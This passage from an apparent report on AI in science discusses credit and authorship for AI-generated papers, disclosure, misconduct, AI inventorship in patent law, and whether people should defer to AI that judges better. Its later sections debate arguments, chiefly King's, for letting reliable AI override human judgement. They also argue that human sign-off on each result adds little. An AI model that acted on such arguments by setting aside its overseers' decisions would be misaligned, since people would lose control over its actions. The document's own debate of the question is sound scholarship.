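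A paper could also name the company. OpenAI did so for its disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May, and one of its researchers objected when a blogger singled out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. In *Authorship in the AI Age*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow agreed that the achievement belonged to the whole company. He thought that if OpenAI submitted the paper for publication, it should list everyone who had worked on the model, with at least a corresponding author to deal with legal matters. That would credit even an engineer who improved the model's memory use and may never have heard of Erdős's conjecture. A reader who found an error would find the corresponding author more useful than the full list.

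Other researchers have found a simpler solution. According to Scientific American, Ananth and Sahai say in a paper that a model produced the construction and the main proof ideas. They refined and verified the work, and they say they take responsibility for its claims. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that an internal version of ChatGPT solved a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, after running for 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution and checking the calculations by hand before publishing it with an OpenAI vice president as co-author.

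A person can sign a paper and say in it that the ideas came from a model, so OpenAI could have listed a human author without being dishonest. The obstacle in October was the number of papers, because few people could honestly sign 722.

Even honest bylines don't settle how much credit people deserve. Another researcher, Ragavan, used the same underlying model as Ananth and Sahai and submitted an overlapping paper three hours and 18 minutes after theirs. Mathematicians usually admire a person who reaches a result independently. It is less clear how much to admire two teams for getting similar ideas from one model on the same day, though each still deserves credit for its checking.

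### Certifying what one does not understand

Resnik told Science that people cannot morally take responsibility for something they do not understand, and that nobody should publish a paper if people do not understand what the AI did. Taken literally, the first claim would rule out much ordinary science. A surgeon on a large clinical trial often cannot follow the statistician's model but still signs the paper. Under ICMJE's fourth criterion, she must ensure that questions get answered, and she can do that by asking the statistician.

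When only a model has worked on a paper, there is no statistician to ask, so somebody has to understand each part or have another good reason to trust it. For a theorem, Lean can provide that reason, and a person who has checked the coded statement can answer for its truth without following the proof. That check does not let her answer for whether the proof uses another mathematician's idea without credit, which was the main complaint about OpenAI's August results. Medicine has nothing comparable to Lean, and Resnik's rule is much more convincing there.

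His second claim is harder to accept for mathematics. If OpenAI had withheld every proof its staff did not understand, other people would have had no chance to understand them. A journal can still refuse such a proof until somebody understands it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who said one of the October papers would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as an editor.

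According to Prothom Alo, Earp proposes that at least one person act as a certifying author, who verifies the final result. Listing her name would indicate that she had checked the paper, but not that she had thought of it. Earp (2026) did something similar in *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship*, where he published an essay that Claude had mostly produced and explained that his name in the byline meant "something like editorship" or perhaps "schmauthorship".

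A certifying author would give readers somebody to write to. But she would take the blame for mistakes in a proof for which she gets little credit, and a university deciding on her promotion might ignore the work. Few people would volunteer, so AI companies would probably have to pay certifiers, and a certifier who depends on the company has a reason to be lenient. Journals could reduce this problem by printing what she did and did not check. A statement such as "I compared the Lean statement with the theorem and searched for earlier work, but did not read section 4" would help a reader far more than a signature.

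### Grading the knowledge and the human part separately

In *Rethinking Publication*, Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) propose changing what a journal certifies. They argue that when a journal accepts a paper, it vouches both that the knowledge is sound and that a qualified person produced it. Reviewers could assess both at once when people wrote every paper. Lu and colleagues want reviewers to judge quality first, by the same standards whether a person or a machine produced the paper, and then to grade the contribution by whether the best automated system of the day could have made it.

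A paper gets an A if such a system could have reached it from the problem and the earlier literature, a B if people had to direct the work at identifiable stages, and a C if posing the problem required breaking with the field's consensus in a way that no current system reliably can. In one of their examples, a system compares surveys and reports that social media use is less closely linked to depression among teenagers in some cultures than among American teenagers, which would get an A. The work becomes a B when a researcher realises that stigma may stop some of those teenagers from reporting depression, so the surveys may not be measuring the same thing. Their example of a C in computer science is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

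The grades describe the kind of thinking a paper needed, and an A paper can be extremely valuable. Journals would reserve slots for openly automated papers to give reviewers something to compare with. Reviewers would grade the paper itself, so the scheme would work even if authors lied about using AI. CRediT, an existing list of contributor roles, can't replace the grades because it records that somebody did the "conceptualization" but not whether a machine could have done it.

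Reviewers would struggle with the grading, however. They would have to know what the best system could do at the time, and in 2026 the best systems for mathematics were unreleased models inside companies. Lu and colleagues also concede that people can recognise a C only in retrospect, because most reviewers would at first consider such an idea insufficiently supported. Grading would also add to reviewers' work when, as Scientific American reports, mathematics editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

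Under this scheme, a journal could accept OpenAI's October proofs if they are correct and clearly written, without anyone having to pretend that a person found them. But a grade doesn't identify anyone who will correct a mistake. Lu and colleagues rely on authorship for that, yet they allow a researcher to contribute only the idea, without claiming to have verified what the system did with it. If such a paper has no other author, nobody is responsible for its errors. A journal that adopted the grades would still need something like Earp's certifier.

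Separating credit from responsibility could also help people whom journals now overlook. A Nature article, described in the Russian report *ИИ уже пишет научные статьи, а в Nature поднимают вопрос* (2026), raises the question of why AI-assisted literature synthesis should earn authorship if a research assistant who does the same work is not listed as an author. It also mentions the people who label data for AI models, whom papers often do not acknowledge.

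### How many authors disclose

All these schemes are more ambitious than the present rule, which most authors seem to ignore. Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University sorted more than 5,000 journals by their AI policies and estimated how much AI text over a million papers contained. More than 3,500 of the journals required disclosure. Suspected AI use was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without one, and most papers that showed signs of it disclosed nothing. Lu and colleagues, citing the same research, report that about 0.1% of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, or about 75 papers, disclosed AI use. If a fifth of the authors had used AI, only about one user in 200 disclosed it.

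Medical journals have recorded higher rates. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters, which found that 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed using AI. Actual use is probably higher here too. In the JAMA Network journals, 68% of the disclosures were for correcting or refining language.

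Authors have little reason to disclose their use of AI. Lu and colleagues observe that disclosure carries stigma and uncertain liability and brings no reward. The disclosures authors do make are often uninformative. Times Higher Education's *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* criticises the statement "The author used AI for language editing" for leaving out whether AI also wrote code, summarised documents or suggested how to frame the argument. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants mathematics journals to require detailed statements and gives one of his own. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words he could define but not remember, and help with the bibliography. He wrote all the text himself.

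Disclosure tells readers something, but Véronique Kiermer, chief scientific officer of the publisher PLOS, warned in the Science article that it becomes meaningless if journals also require it for help with spelling and grammar. Editors might get more honest answers by asking only whether AI produced any of the data, analysis, arguments or references, and who checked them.

Journals cannot rely on software to catch AI-written papers. Lu and colleagues cite an early OpenAI detector that caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, in a batch of 1,000 papers, 200 of them written by AI, it would correctly flag 52 and wrongly flag 72. Newer detectors may do better, but Times Higher Education warns that they still lead to false accusations, especially against non-native English speakers.

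Invented references are much easier to catch, because an editor can look up whether a cited paper exists. *Yapay zeka bilimi baltalayabilir mi?*, from the Turkish public broadcaster's TRT Haber, reports that Cornell researchers counted 147,000 fake references in one year. Publishers could check for these automatically before sending a paper to reviewers, which would avoid arguments about who used which tools.

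### Fifteen researchers at work

Low disclosure does not prove that authors fail to check what AI gives them. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and two colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, use AI tools to explore the literature and look for research questions. The participants thought aloud during sessions of 60 to 90 minutes.

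Most of them tried to keep the important judgements for themselves. Ten limited AI to organising and other peripheral tasks, and nine said people had to make the final scholarly judgement. Eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes repeatedly. Seven were bothered that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed. One said the platform "always gives you an answer, even when it's not directly related".

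This is roughly the oversight Resnik and colleagues ask for, but the study probably shows it at its best. The participants knew researchers were watching them, and many had learned to do research before AI tools were common. One professor in the group worried that students would not know when a piece of information applied.

The participants were also more inclined to trust a new paper if they knew the author's earlier work, and one said she recognised the key figures in her field. When they didn't know any of the authors, they looked at the methods, the citations and the journal. A manuscript from OpenAI's October collection has no human author and has not been through a journal, so readers can't use either to judge it.

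### When carelessness becomes misconduct

Journals can correct, reject or retract a paper, and Branas and Levine list undisclosed generative AI and fabricated citations among the possible grounds. In practice, an obvious mistake often exposes the problem. In 2023 the journal Physica Scripta retracted a paper in which a reader had found the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. The authors had not declared that they used it. The next year a Frontiers journal retracted a review within days because it contained a picture of a rat with impossible anatomy. Its authors had disclosed that AI made the picture but had neglected their duty to check it.

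A finding of research misconduct is more serious and can end a career. American federal policy defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that departs significantly from accepted practice, and a finding requires that someone committed it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A revised rule for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, applies from 2026 and defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

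This largely prevents scientists from using software's lack of intentions as an excuse, because the question becomes what the scientist knew and did. Resnik and colleagues think it would be reckless to use AI to conduct research without reviewing its output. Resnik and Hosseini have also argued that invented citations may be misconduct where they function as data.

Suppose a doctoral student asks an agent to compile 60 clinical trials of a blood pressure drug as her data, and the agent invents two of them. If she knows that such tools invent references and publishes the table without looking at it, she is indifferent to a known risk, and it seems fair to call her reckless. If she looks up all 60 reports, removes the two invented trials and misreads one number in another report, she has made an honest error.

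The difficult case is a student who looks up ten trials at random, finds them all and stops. She would miss both invented trials about 69% of the time (50/60 × 49/59 ≈ 0.69). She was careless, since looking up the other 50 would have taken an afternoon, but she was not indifferent. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that universities need clearer guidance on the line between negligence and recklessness. They also say it would be unprecedented to charge a scientist with misconduct that an AI agent performed, so no committee has yet had to draw that line in such a case.

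Neither kind of penalty applies to OpenAI's manuscripts. The company put them in its own online repository, so no journal had to accept them, and the federal policy covers only research that the government funds or is asked to fund. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that OpenAI published procedures for revising and citing the papers, and within days several had been amended or retracted. OpenAI acted as a responsible author should, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

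## Patent law and the human inventor

A company must name a human inventor to get an American patent, even though OpenAI could put 722 manuscripts online without naming a human author. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, selling or using an invention, usually for 20 years, in exchange for publishing how it works. The owner can also license the invention and set conditions on how others use it. When the Broad Institute licensed its CRISPR patents to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it forbade Monsanto to make sterile seeds with the technique or to spread altered genes through wild populations.

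Naming the inventor helps settle who owns a patent, because the right to it normally starts with the inventor and passes from them to others. If a chemist invents a drug as part of her job, her employer can usually apply for the patent but has to name her. If a friend outside the company invented the drug, the employer has no such right, as Bayındır and Danaher explain in *Why We Should Recognize AI as an Inventor* (2025). The inventor and the applicant are often different, as when ReNegade Therapeutics filed the patent that names Mestre as a co-inventor.

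### Thaler's applications

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he calls DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). He says that it invented a flashing emergency beacon and a food container with a fractal shape without his direction. He applied for British patents on both in late 2018 and for American ones in July 2019, naming DABUS as the sole inventor. American law requires inventors to swear that they are the original inventor, so Thaler submitted a statement on DABUS's behalf. He also filed a document meant to transfer DABUS's rights to himself.

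The patent offices refused the applications but did not dispute Thaler's account of the facts. The courts therefore decided only the legal consequences if DABUS had invented something, and never examined whether it had.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the American appeal court for patents, held that an inventor must be a human being. It relied mainly on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, a word the US Supreme Court had already held ordinarily means a human being. The judges found further support in the Act's use of "himself" and "herself" but not "itself". They also noted that an inventor has to swear to a belief, and saw no evidence that DABUS, the AI system in the case, could believe anything.

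Thaler pointed out that the Act elsewhere uses the word "whoever", which includes companies. The judges replied that a company can infringe a patent, but that this has no bearing on whether a non-human can invent. Thaler also argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation, which the judges dismissed as speculative. They did not decide whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

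The UK Supreme Court reached the same result that December in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), but said more about ownership. Under the Patents Act 1977, the inventor is the person who came up with the inventive concept, and anyone else who wants the patent must claim through that person. Thaler argued that he owned DABUS and so owned whatever it invented, much as the owner of a cow owns her calf. The court answered that this doctrine applies to tangible property, and an invention is intangible. The distinction makes sense because any number of companies can make the container at once, whereas only one farmer can keep the calf. Stopping those companies requires a right created by Parliament, and Parliament had not created one for owners of inventive machines.

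If Thaler's account is true, nobody can patent the container in Britain. As far as patent law is concerned, anyone there is free to make or use it.

### Other countries' answers

South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office doesn't examine whether applications deserve a patent. An Australian court also sided with him in 2021, reasoning that an inventor is an "agent", which could be a person or a thing. That decision was reversed the following year, according to *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of self-driving laboratories and their policy implications. In November 2026, Bahebe and Li reported in *The recognition pathway* that the major patent authorities and courts had consistently refused to accept AI inventors, most recently in Switzerland and Japan.

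In Germany and Switzerland, a person who uses AI to make an invention can sometimes be named as its inventor. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* reports that Germany's Federal Patent Court let Thaler name himself as the inventor "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention". A Swiss court held in June 2025 that a person could be the inventor if he contributed substantially to the AI's data processing, recognised the result as an invention and applied for the patent. The outcome can therefore depend on how a person describes his own part. Thaler failed in Britain and the United States because he insisted that he had played no part in the invention.

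### A chemist and a thousand molecules

American courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. Conception means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A goal or a research plan isn't enough. The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research.

Suppose a chemist at a paint company wants a molecule that stops barnacles from sticking to ships. She describes the problem to an AI system, which proposes 1,000 molecules. She picks one, makes it, and finds that barnacles avoid it. She started with only a goal, and when she got the list she didn't know which molecules would work. After the experiment she has a definite idea of a working invention, but it is less clear that she conceived it, since the structure came from the software.

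The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has given its examiners two different ways to approach such a case. Its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) borrowed a test that courts use for joint inventors. Each person must contribute significantly to the invention, the contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what is already well known. The USPTO applied this test even to a person working alone with AI, and required a significant human contribution to every claim in the patent.

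That comparison with the whole invention is difficult here. Chemists often estimate that about 10⁶⁰ drug-sized molecules are possible. If the software searched that many, it discarded all but one in 10⁵⁷, while the chemist discarded 999 out of 1,000. Her part looks tiny by this measure but may have been harder, because most of the 10⁶⁰ would have been hopeless, and nobody could tell from the list which of the last thousand would work.

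In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew this approach. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) explains that the change carried out President Trump's order to remove policies that might hold back American AI. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the test for joint inventors applies only when several people work together. AI is not a person, so the test does not apply to a chemist who works alone with AI software. An examiner asks only whether she conceived the molecule, just as if she had used a microscope.

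In 2024, the USPTO listed examples of what would and would not count. It listed none in 2025, so the answers in the right-hand column below are less certain.

| What the chemist did | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the software the problem and filed its top answer | Probably not an inventor | Doubtful, because she began with only a goal |
| Wrote a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution | Possibly an inventor | An inventor if she already had the solution in mind |
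| Picked number 412 and showed that it worked | Possibly an inventor | Arguably an inventor |
| Changed number 412 significantly to make it work | Possibly an inventor | Probably an inventor |
| Only owned or supervised the software | Not an inventor | Not an inventor |

A 2020 Federal Circuit decision supports the chemist who ran the experiment. The court accepted as a joint inventor a scientist who had found sequences with an automated search of a biological database and then shown by experiment which tumours carried the protein in question. Courts also accept that in unpredictable fields, such as much of chemistry, a person may not fully conceive an invention until an experiment succeeds.

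The best argument against her is that learning of someone else's invention is not the same as conceiving it. If a colleague had handed her the structure and told her what it did, the colleague would be the inventor. The USPTO now says that inventors may take ideas from AI, just as they may from books or other people, but it doesn't say what happens when the AI supplies the whole idea. *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions*, a law firm summary on Mondaq, concludes that recognising and pursuing a valuable AI output "may now suffice". A court could still disagree, because guidance to examiners does not bind judges.

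Bahebe and Li want to make this kind of recognition an explicit basis for inventorship. Their examples include OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor that the company Profluent announced in 2024. AI generated a protein that differs from the usual one in 403 places, and people then chose it, made it and tested it. Under their proposal, a researcher would have to keep dated records of what she was looking for and why she chose one candidate over the others. Picking at random or following the software's ranking would not count. This seems sensible, and it would reward the chemist for the judgement that people are supposed to contribute. But it would be easy to abuse, since she could follow the ranking and then write a thoughtful explanation for her choice.

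### The claim as a legal rule

The USPTO describes AI systems as "instruments", analogous to laboratory equipment, that may "provide services and generate ideas" but remain tools of the person who conceived the invention. Noble and the Royal Society use this argument from instruments to say what scientists should do, whereas the USPTO uses it to decide who can have a patent.

American law recognizes only human inventors, even if an AI system conceives an invention with no human help. In that case, either nobody gets a patent, or somebody signs as the inventor and hopes no one objects. Every American patent names a person, but that isn't evidence that a person had every idea. In 2024, the USPTO acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor if a human did them.

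Examiners also presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so they will rarely discover that a person's contribution has been exaggerated. A competitor might discover it years later, when the patent is valuable enough to challenge. Companies therefore have a reason to understate AI's role in patent applications while promoting it everywhere else. Anthropic's statement that Claude "autonomously discovered" a system in viral DNA was good publicity, but it would be awkward evidence if the company ever wanted to patent a use of that system.

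### The case for naming the machine

Bayındır and Danaher, of the University of Galway, think patent law should recognise AI systems as inventors. They do not claim that AI has a mind or deserves rights. Under their proposal, the patent application would name the AI system as the inventor, and a person or company would own the patent.

Bayındır and Danaher argue that patent offices should judge inventions by whether they are new, useful and not obvious, however the ideas arose. American courts once required a "flash of genius", which could have excluded the results of methodical laboratory work, and Congress abolished that requirement. Bayındır and Danaher see the demand for a human inventor as a similar mistake. They add that if anyone can copy the results of inventive AI, companies will invest less in it or keep the results secret. In the World Economic Forum's *If AI invents something,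 who should be credited?* (2016), Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who later represented Thaler, had already made the argument about investment.

This argument is weaker where AI makes inventing cheap. The public pays for patents through higher prices, and accepts this to get inventions it would otherwise not have. If any company can find a good barnacle repellent in an afternoon, there is little reason to grant one of them a 20-year monopoly. Bayındır and Danaher largely accept this point and suggest that AI inventions might need a shorter term and a stricter test of obviousness. Their argument is stronger for drugs, because most of the cost comes from clinical trials, which are no cheaper when software has proposed the molecule.

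They also warn that the present rule encourages people to lie. John Koza, a pioneer of software that evolves its own designs, has suggested that he and his team named themselves as the inventors to get patents on inventions that AI had made. If applicants hide AI's role, patent offices cannot tell how easy an invention was, and may grant too many patents. Naming the machine as the inventor is one remedy for this serious problem. Patent offices could instead require applicants to describe what AI did, and penalise false answers, while still granting the patent to a person.

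The usual objection to naming software as an inventor is that it can neither own a patent nor answer for one. Bahebe and Li ask who would sign the declaration, transfer the rights or answer for a false statement. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* adds that inventorship implies moral agency. Resnik and colleagues exclude AI from authorship because, in their view, it lacks that agency.

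Bayındır and Danaher have a fair answer on signing, because a new law could require the owner to sign the statement and take responsibility for it. Ownership is harder to settle. Thaler built, owned and ran DABUS, so he had the strongest claim to its patents. But the chemist rented her software from one company, works for another, and used a model trained on data from hundreds of laboratories. Bayındır and Danaher say that all of these might share ownership according to what they contributed, but leave the details to others.

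Those details determine who controls the invention. If the owner of an AI system automatically had the first right to its inventions, a few AI companies could decide who may use molecules that their customers asked for and tested. The present rule gives the first right to the person who did the work, and customers can bargain from there. A legislature that wanted to protect AI inventions could keep this advantage by granting the patent to whoever arranged the search, which would be more honest than pretending that the chemist thought of the molecule. Britain's copyright act of 1988 took a similar approach to computer-generated works.

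### Liability for how people use an invention

Inventors and their lawyers must answer to the patent office. Lowenstein Sandler's *USPTO Issues Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which covers the 2024 guidance, explains that applicants must disclose evidence that an AI system made a named inventor's supposed contribution. Their lawyers should ask who invented what. These duties protect the public from invalid patents, and an applicant who neglects them may lose the patent.

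Patent law does not make the inventor liable for harm that the invention causes. Suppose the barnacle repellent goes on sale and kills oysters in a harbour. The oyster farmers would probably sue the paint company for selling a harmful product, or the shipyard for letting it wash into the water. The chemist might be liable if she had hidden a test in which oysters died, but she would be liable for hiding the test, whether or not the patent named her.

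The paint company cannot be an inventor under American law, but it can own the patent, sell the paint and pay damages. It can also refuse to license the molecule to a rival that has found a way to make it safe for oysters. The chemist cannot overrule that decision unless her contract gives her some say.

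## Whether people should decide if AI judges better

The paint company controls the barnacle repellent because it owns the patent, whether or not it has the best judgement. People who want humans to make the decisions in science usually give a different reason, that humans catch AI's mistakes. That reason gets weaker as AI improves. If AI came to weigh evidence and choose research projects better than any person, leaving those decisions to people could mean fewer discoveries and more deaths.

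### The case for deferring

Ross King, who builds robot scientists, thinks authority over a scientific question should go to whoever or whatever has proved most reliable at answering it. In his view, a scientist should not overrule a well-tested machine just because its conclusion goes against her intuition.

His best evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were most common in tasks that involved making a decision. Where AI was better than people, adding a person often made the result worse.

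King draws the same lesson from chess. After losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams of one person and one program. The person's advice helped while programs had weaknesses, but it can become useless or harmful as the programs improve. King expects the same to happen in science.

Suppose an AI system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a scientist answers 85% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree about 185 times, and the AI will be right in 77% of those cases. If the scientist's answer is always accepted, 100 more answers will be wrong than if the AI's answer is. But if a decisive experiment settles every disagreement, the only errors left will be on the seven or eight questions that both got wrong (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075). A less accurate judge can therefore be a very good check, as long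 as she doesn't make the final decision. King also wants experiments to settle such disagreements, but warns that people and AI often learn from the same literature, in which case they will share some mistakes and never notice them.

Delay also causes harm. If a disease kills 40,000 people a year, and scientists spend nine months working out why a cure works before releasing it, 30,000 people die in the meantime. Anyone who insists on human understanding has to explain why it is worth those deaths.

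AI does not yet judge better than people across most of natural science. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, discuss the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. People decide whether to look for a material that conducts well or one that is easy to recycle, and the AI system works from their choice. Bisht and colleagues also asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses, and the models tended to give similar answers. They do not dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, where software reports an error within seconds. In the laboratory, a test can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

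These are good reasons not to defer to AI in a chemistry laboratory today, but a poor basis for a permanent rule, because developers are working on all of the problems behind them.

### What science is for

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026), Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that people should direct science even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient at the core tasks of research. They do not assume that AI shares human values.

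They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. They say that if it gave us a vaccine, we should use it. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works, or carry on the work if the oracle disappeared.

Such a world would have knowledge but not "durable, collective human understanding of the world", which Heidari and Mohseni consider an indispensable aim of science. Understanding is collective when it is spread across many people, none of whom has to grasp everything, and durable when each generation can pass it on. People who understand a claim can explain, challenge and, if necessary, reject it, and they can do the work without depending on a particular AI system.

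Heidari and Mohseni value this understanding partly for its own sake. It also lets a society notice and repair failures, including those of its AI systems, and it lets people contest what they rely on, which they must be able to do to govern themselves.

Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test for delegating scientific tasks to AI and apply it to each phase of a project. First, scientists may delegate a task only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. The public and its institutions should have authority over the goals and uses of research, and researchers over its methods and interpretation.

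| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Propose questions and hypotheses | A named researcher chooses, gives reasons and can reject the proposals |
| Choosing methods | Suggest and criticise methods | Researchers adopt only methods they understand |
| Doing the work | Depends on the field: it may screen papers for a literature review, but not replace an ethnographer among the people she studies | Beginners work without AI until they are competent |
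| Checking results | Almost everything, including finding errors | Researchers understand any correction that changes a result |
| Interpreting | Offer alternative readings | A named author answers for each conclusion |
| Writing | Polish and elaborate an argument | Authors work out the argument first and can defend every claim |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A named reviewer judges the central argument |
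| Supervising | Help trainees where the test permits it | Senior researchers teach, and trainees build their skills unaided |

These are default practices that each field can adapt. Heidari and Mohseni try to avoid unenforceable rules, since no one can check whether a researcher formed her own interpretation before asking a model for one. They would test her understanding in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, where she has to answer without help.

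Heidari discloses in their own paper that the wording of the two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, which she adopted with minor changes. This is consistent with the test, because she and Mohseni chose the argument and can defend it. AI can therefore do a great deal to shape a theory of its own limits without breaking the theory's rules.

### Answers that nobody understands yet

Some results will arrive faster than people can understand them. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that consists of some 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent researchers reported that Lean accepted the code within hours, but they think understanding it may take years.

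Heidari and Mohseni would let people use such findings if papers label them as verified but not understood. Anyone whose argument relies on one would have to say so. Funders would pay people to explain these findings, starting with the ones that would do the most harm if they failed.

This also answers much of the argument about lives. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and Heidari and Mohseni would likewise let them use a cure as soon as trials show that it works. So the lack of an explanation alone would not cause the nine-month delay in the example.

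In some emergencies, researchers might have to skip understanding their results, for instance by leaving all the interpretation to AI. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide on it democratically, the researchers disclose it, and explaining the results gets priority afterwards. The democratic decision is the weak point, because an epidemic can spread widely while a parliament debates, so parliaments would need to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency.

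Heidari and Mohseni admit that some downside remains. A scientist who spends a year explaining why an effective drug works is not spending that year looking for the next one.

### Accuracy, understanding and authority

People could have a claim to decide because they judge more accurately, because they need to understand, or because they have legitimate authority over what research is for. AI that judges better would affect each reason differently.

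If AI answers a question more reliably than a scientist, she should not overrule it on grounds of accuracy, so the argument that people should decide because they are more accurate mostly fails. Somebody still has to establish that the AI is better, that it stays better in a new field and that it is pursuing what people want. Heidari and Mohseni point out that this check can't rely entirely on the systems being checked. It requires people to run tests and experiments, but a person who approves every result may contribute nothing to it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason for involving people would also be weaker if people could confirm that an AI system's aims were sound.

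People would still need to understand discoveries if AI judged better, since no machine can understand something for them. But people can understand decisions they did not make, as a chess student does when learning from a program's moves. King thinks AI scientists should have to teach what they discover, and should pass only if people then perform better than they could by studying the data alone. He cites a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, in which participants could not reliably work out a rule from examples but could apply it to new cases once they were given a learning program's statement of it. If AI could teach everything it found, the need to understand would mainly be a reason for people to keep practising so that their skills do not fade. It would give them little reason to keep making the final decisions. Understanding also matters less to most patients than being cured.

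Even if AI judges better, people have the strongest case for keeping authority over which goals to pursue. Suppose an AI system could predict exactly how a country would divide its medical research budget between malaria and dementia after a full public debate. Heidari and Mohseni compare this prediction to a perfect election forecast, which would not make the vote unnecessary, because the winner's authority comes from people having deliberated and voted.

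A good objection to this comparison is that funders and scientists already choose most research with little input from the people it affects, so an AI system that gathered everyone's preferences might be more democratic. Heidari and Mohseni welcome such systems as advisers and say that the answer to poor deliberation is more inclusive deliberation. Their argument is convincing only if that deliberation takes place. If the alternative is a closed committee of 12 experts, an AI system that has consulted a million people may be more democratic, provided that people can still reject its proposals.

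King agrees that choosing the objectives of research is "a political and ethical decision" that AI should not make autonomously. He disagrees with Heidari and Mohseni mainly about what happens once the objectives are chosen. King thinks the most reliable interpreter of the data should have the most influence, even if it is a machine, while Heidari and Mohseni want a researcher to keep the final judgement.

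People's authority to choose goals also extends to technical choices that involve inductive risk, such as the alarm threshold in breast screening, which trades missed cancers against false alarms. But people can set the threshold once, as a policy, and let software apply it to each mammogram. The best argument for human decisions therefore supports having people make a small number of important decisions, which they can often make in advance. It gives little support to having someone approve each result.

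### The moral crumple zone

Institutions often ask for that kind of approval. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) explains how the person who gives it can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the people who designed and ran it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

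One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to stop the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

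Elish objects that the public account focused mostly on the operators and left out the people who designed the control room and saved money on maintenance, though she does not deny that the operators made mistakes.

She begins with a more recent case. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had recently reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one, whose job was to watch the car drive itself for hours.

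A moral crumple zone is a bad solution to the responsibility gap because people blame whoever was closest to the failure, even when someone else had control.

This person may also be losing the ability to help. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about factories and cockpits in 1983. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to deal with rare, serious failures, but people learned to deal with failures by doing the routine work. Better AI makes this problem worse because failures become rarer and harder to recognise.

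### Two conditions for meaningful control

Philosophers have tried to say what real control would require. Much of their work grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, where the usual safeguard was to keep a human operator involved. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why this is not enough. The operator may have only seconds to decide and may see only what the system shows, and people tend to accept what a machine suggests.

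*Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to people in the circumstances and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that people can trace what the system does to at least one person who designed or used it and has a proper moral understanding of it.

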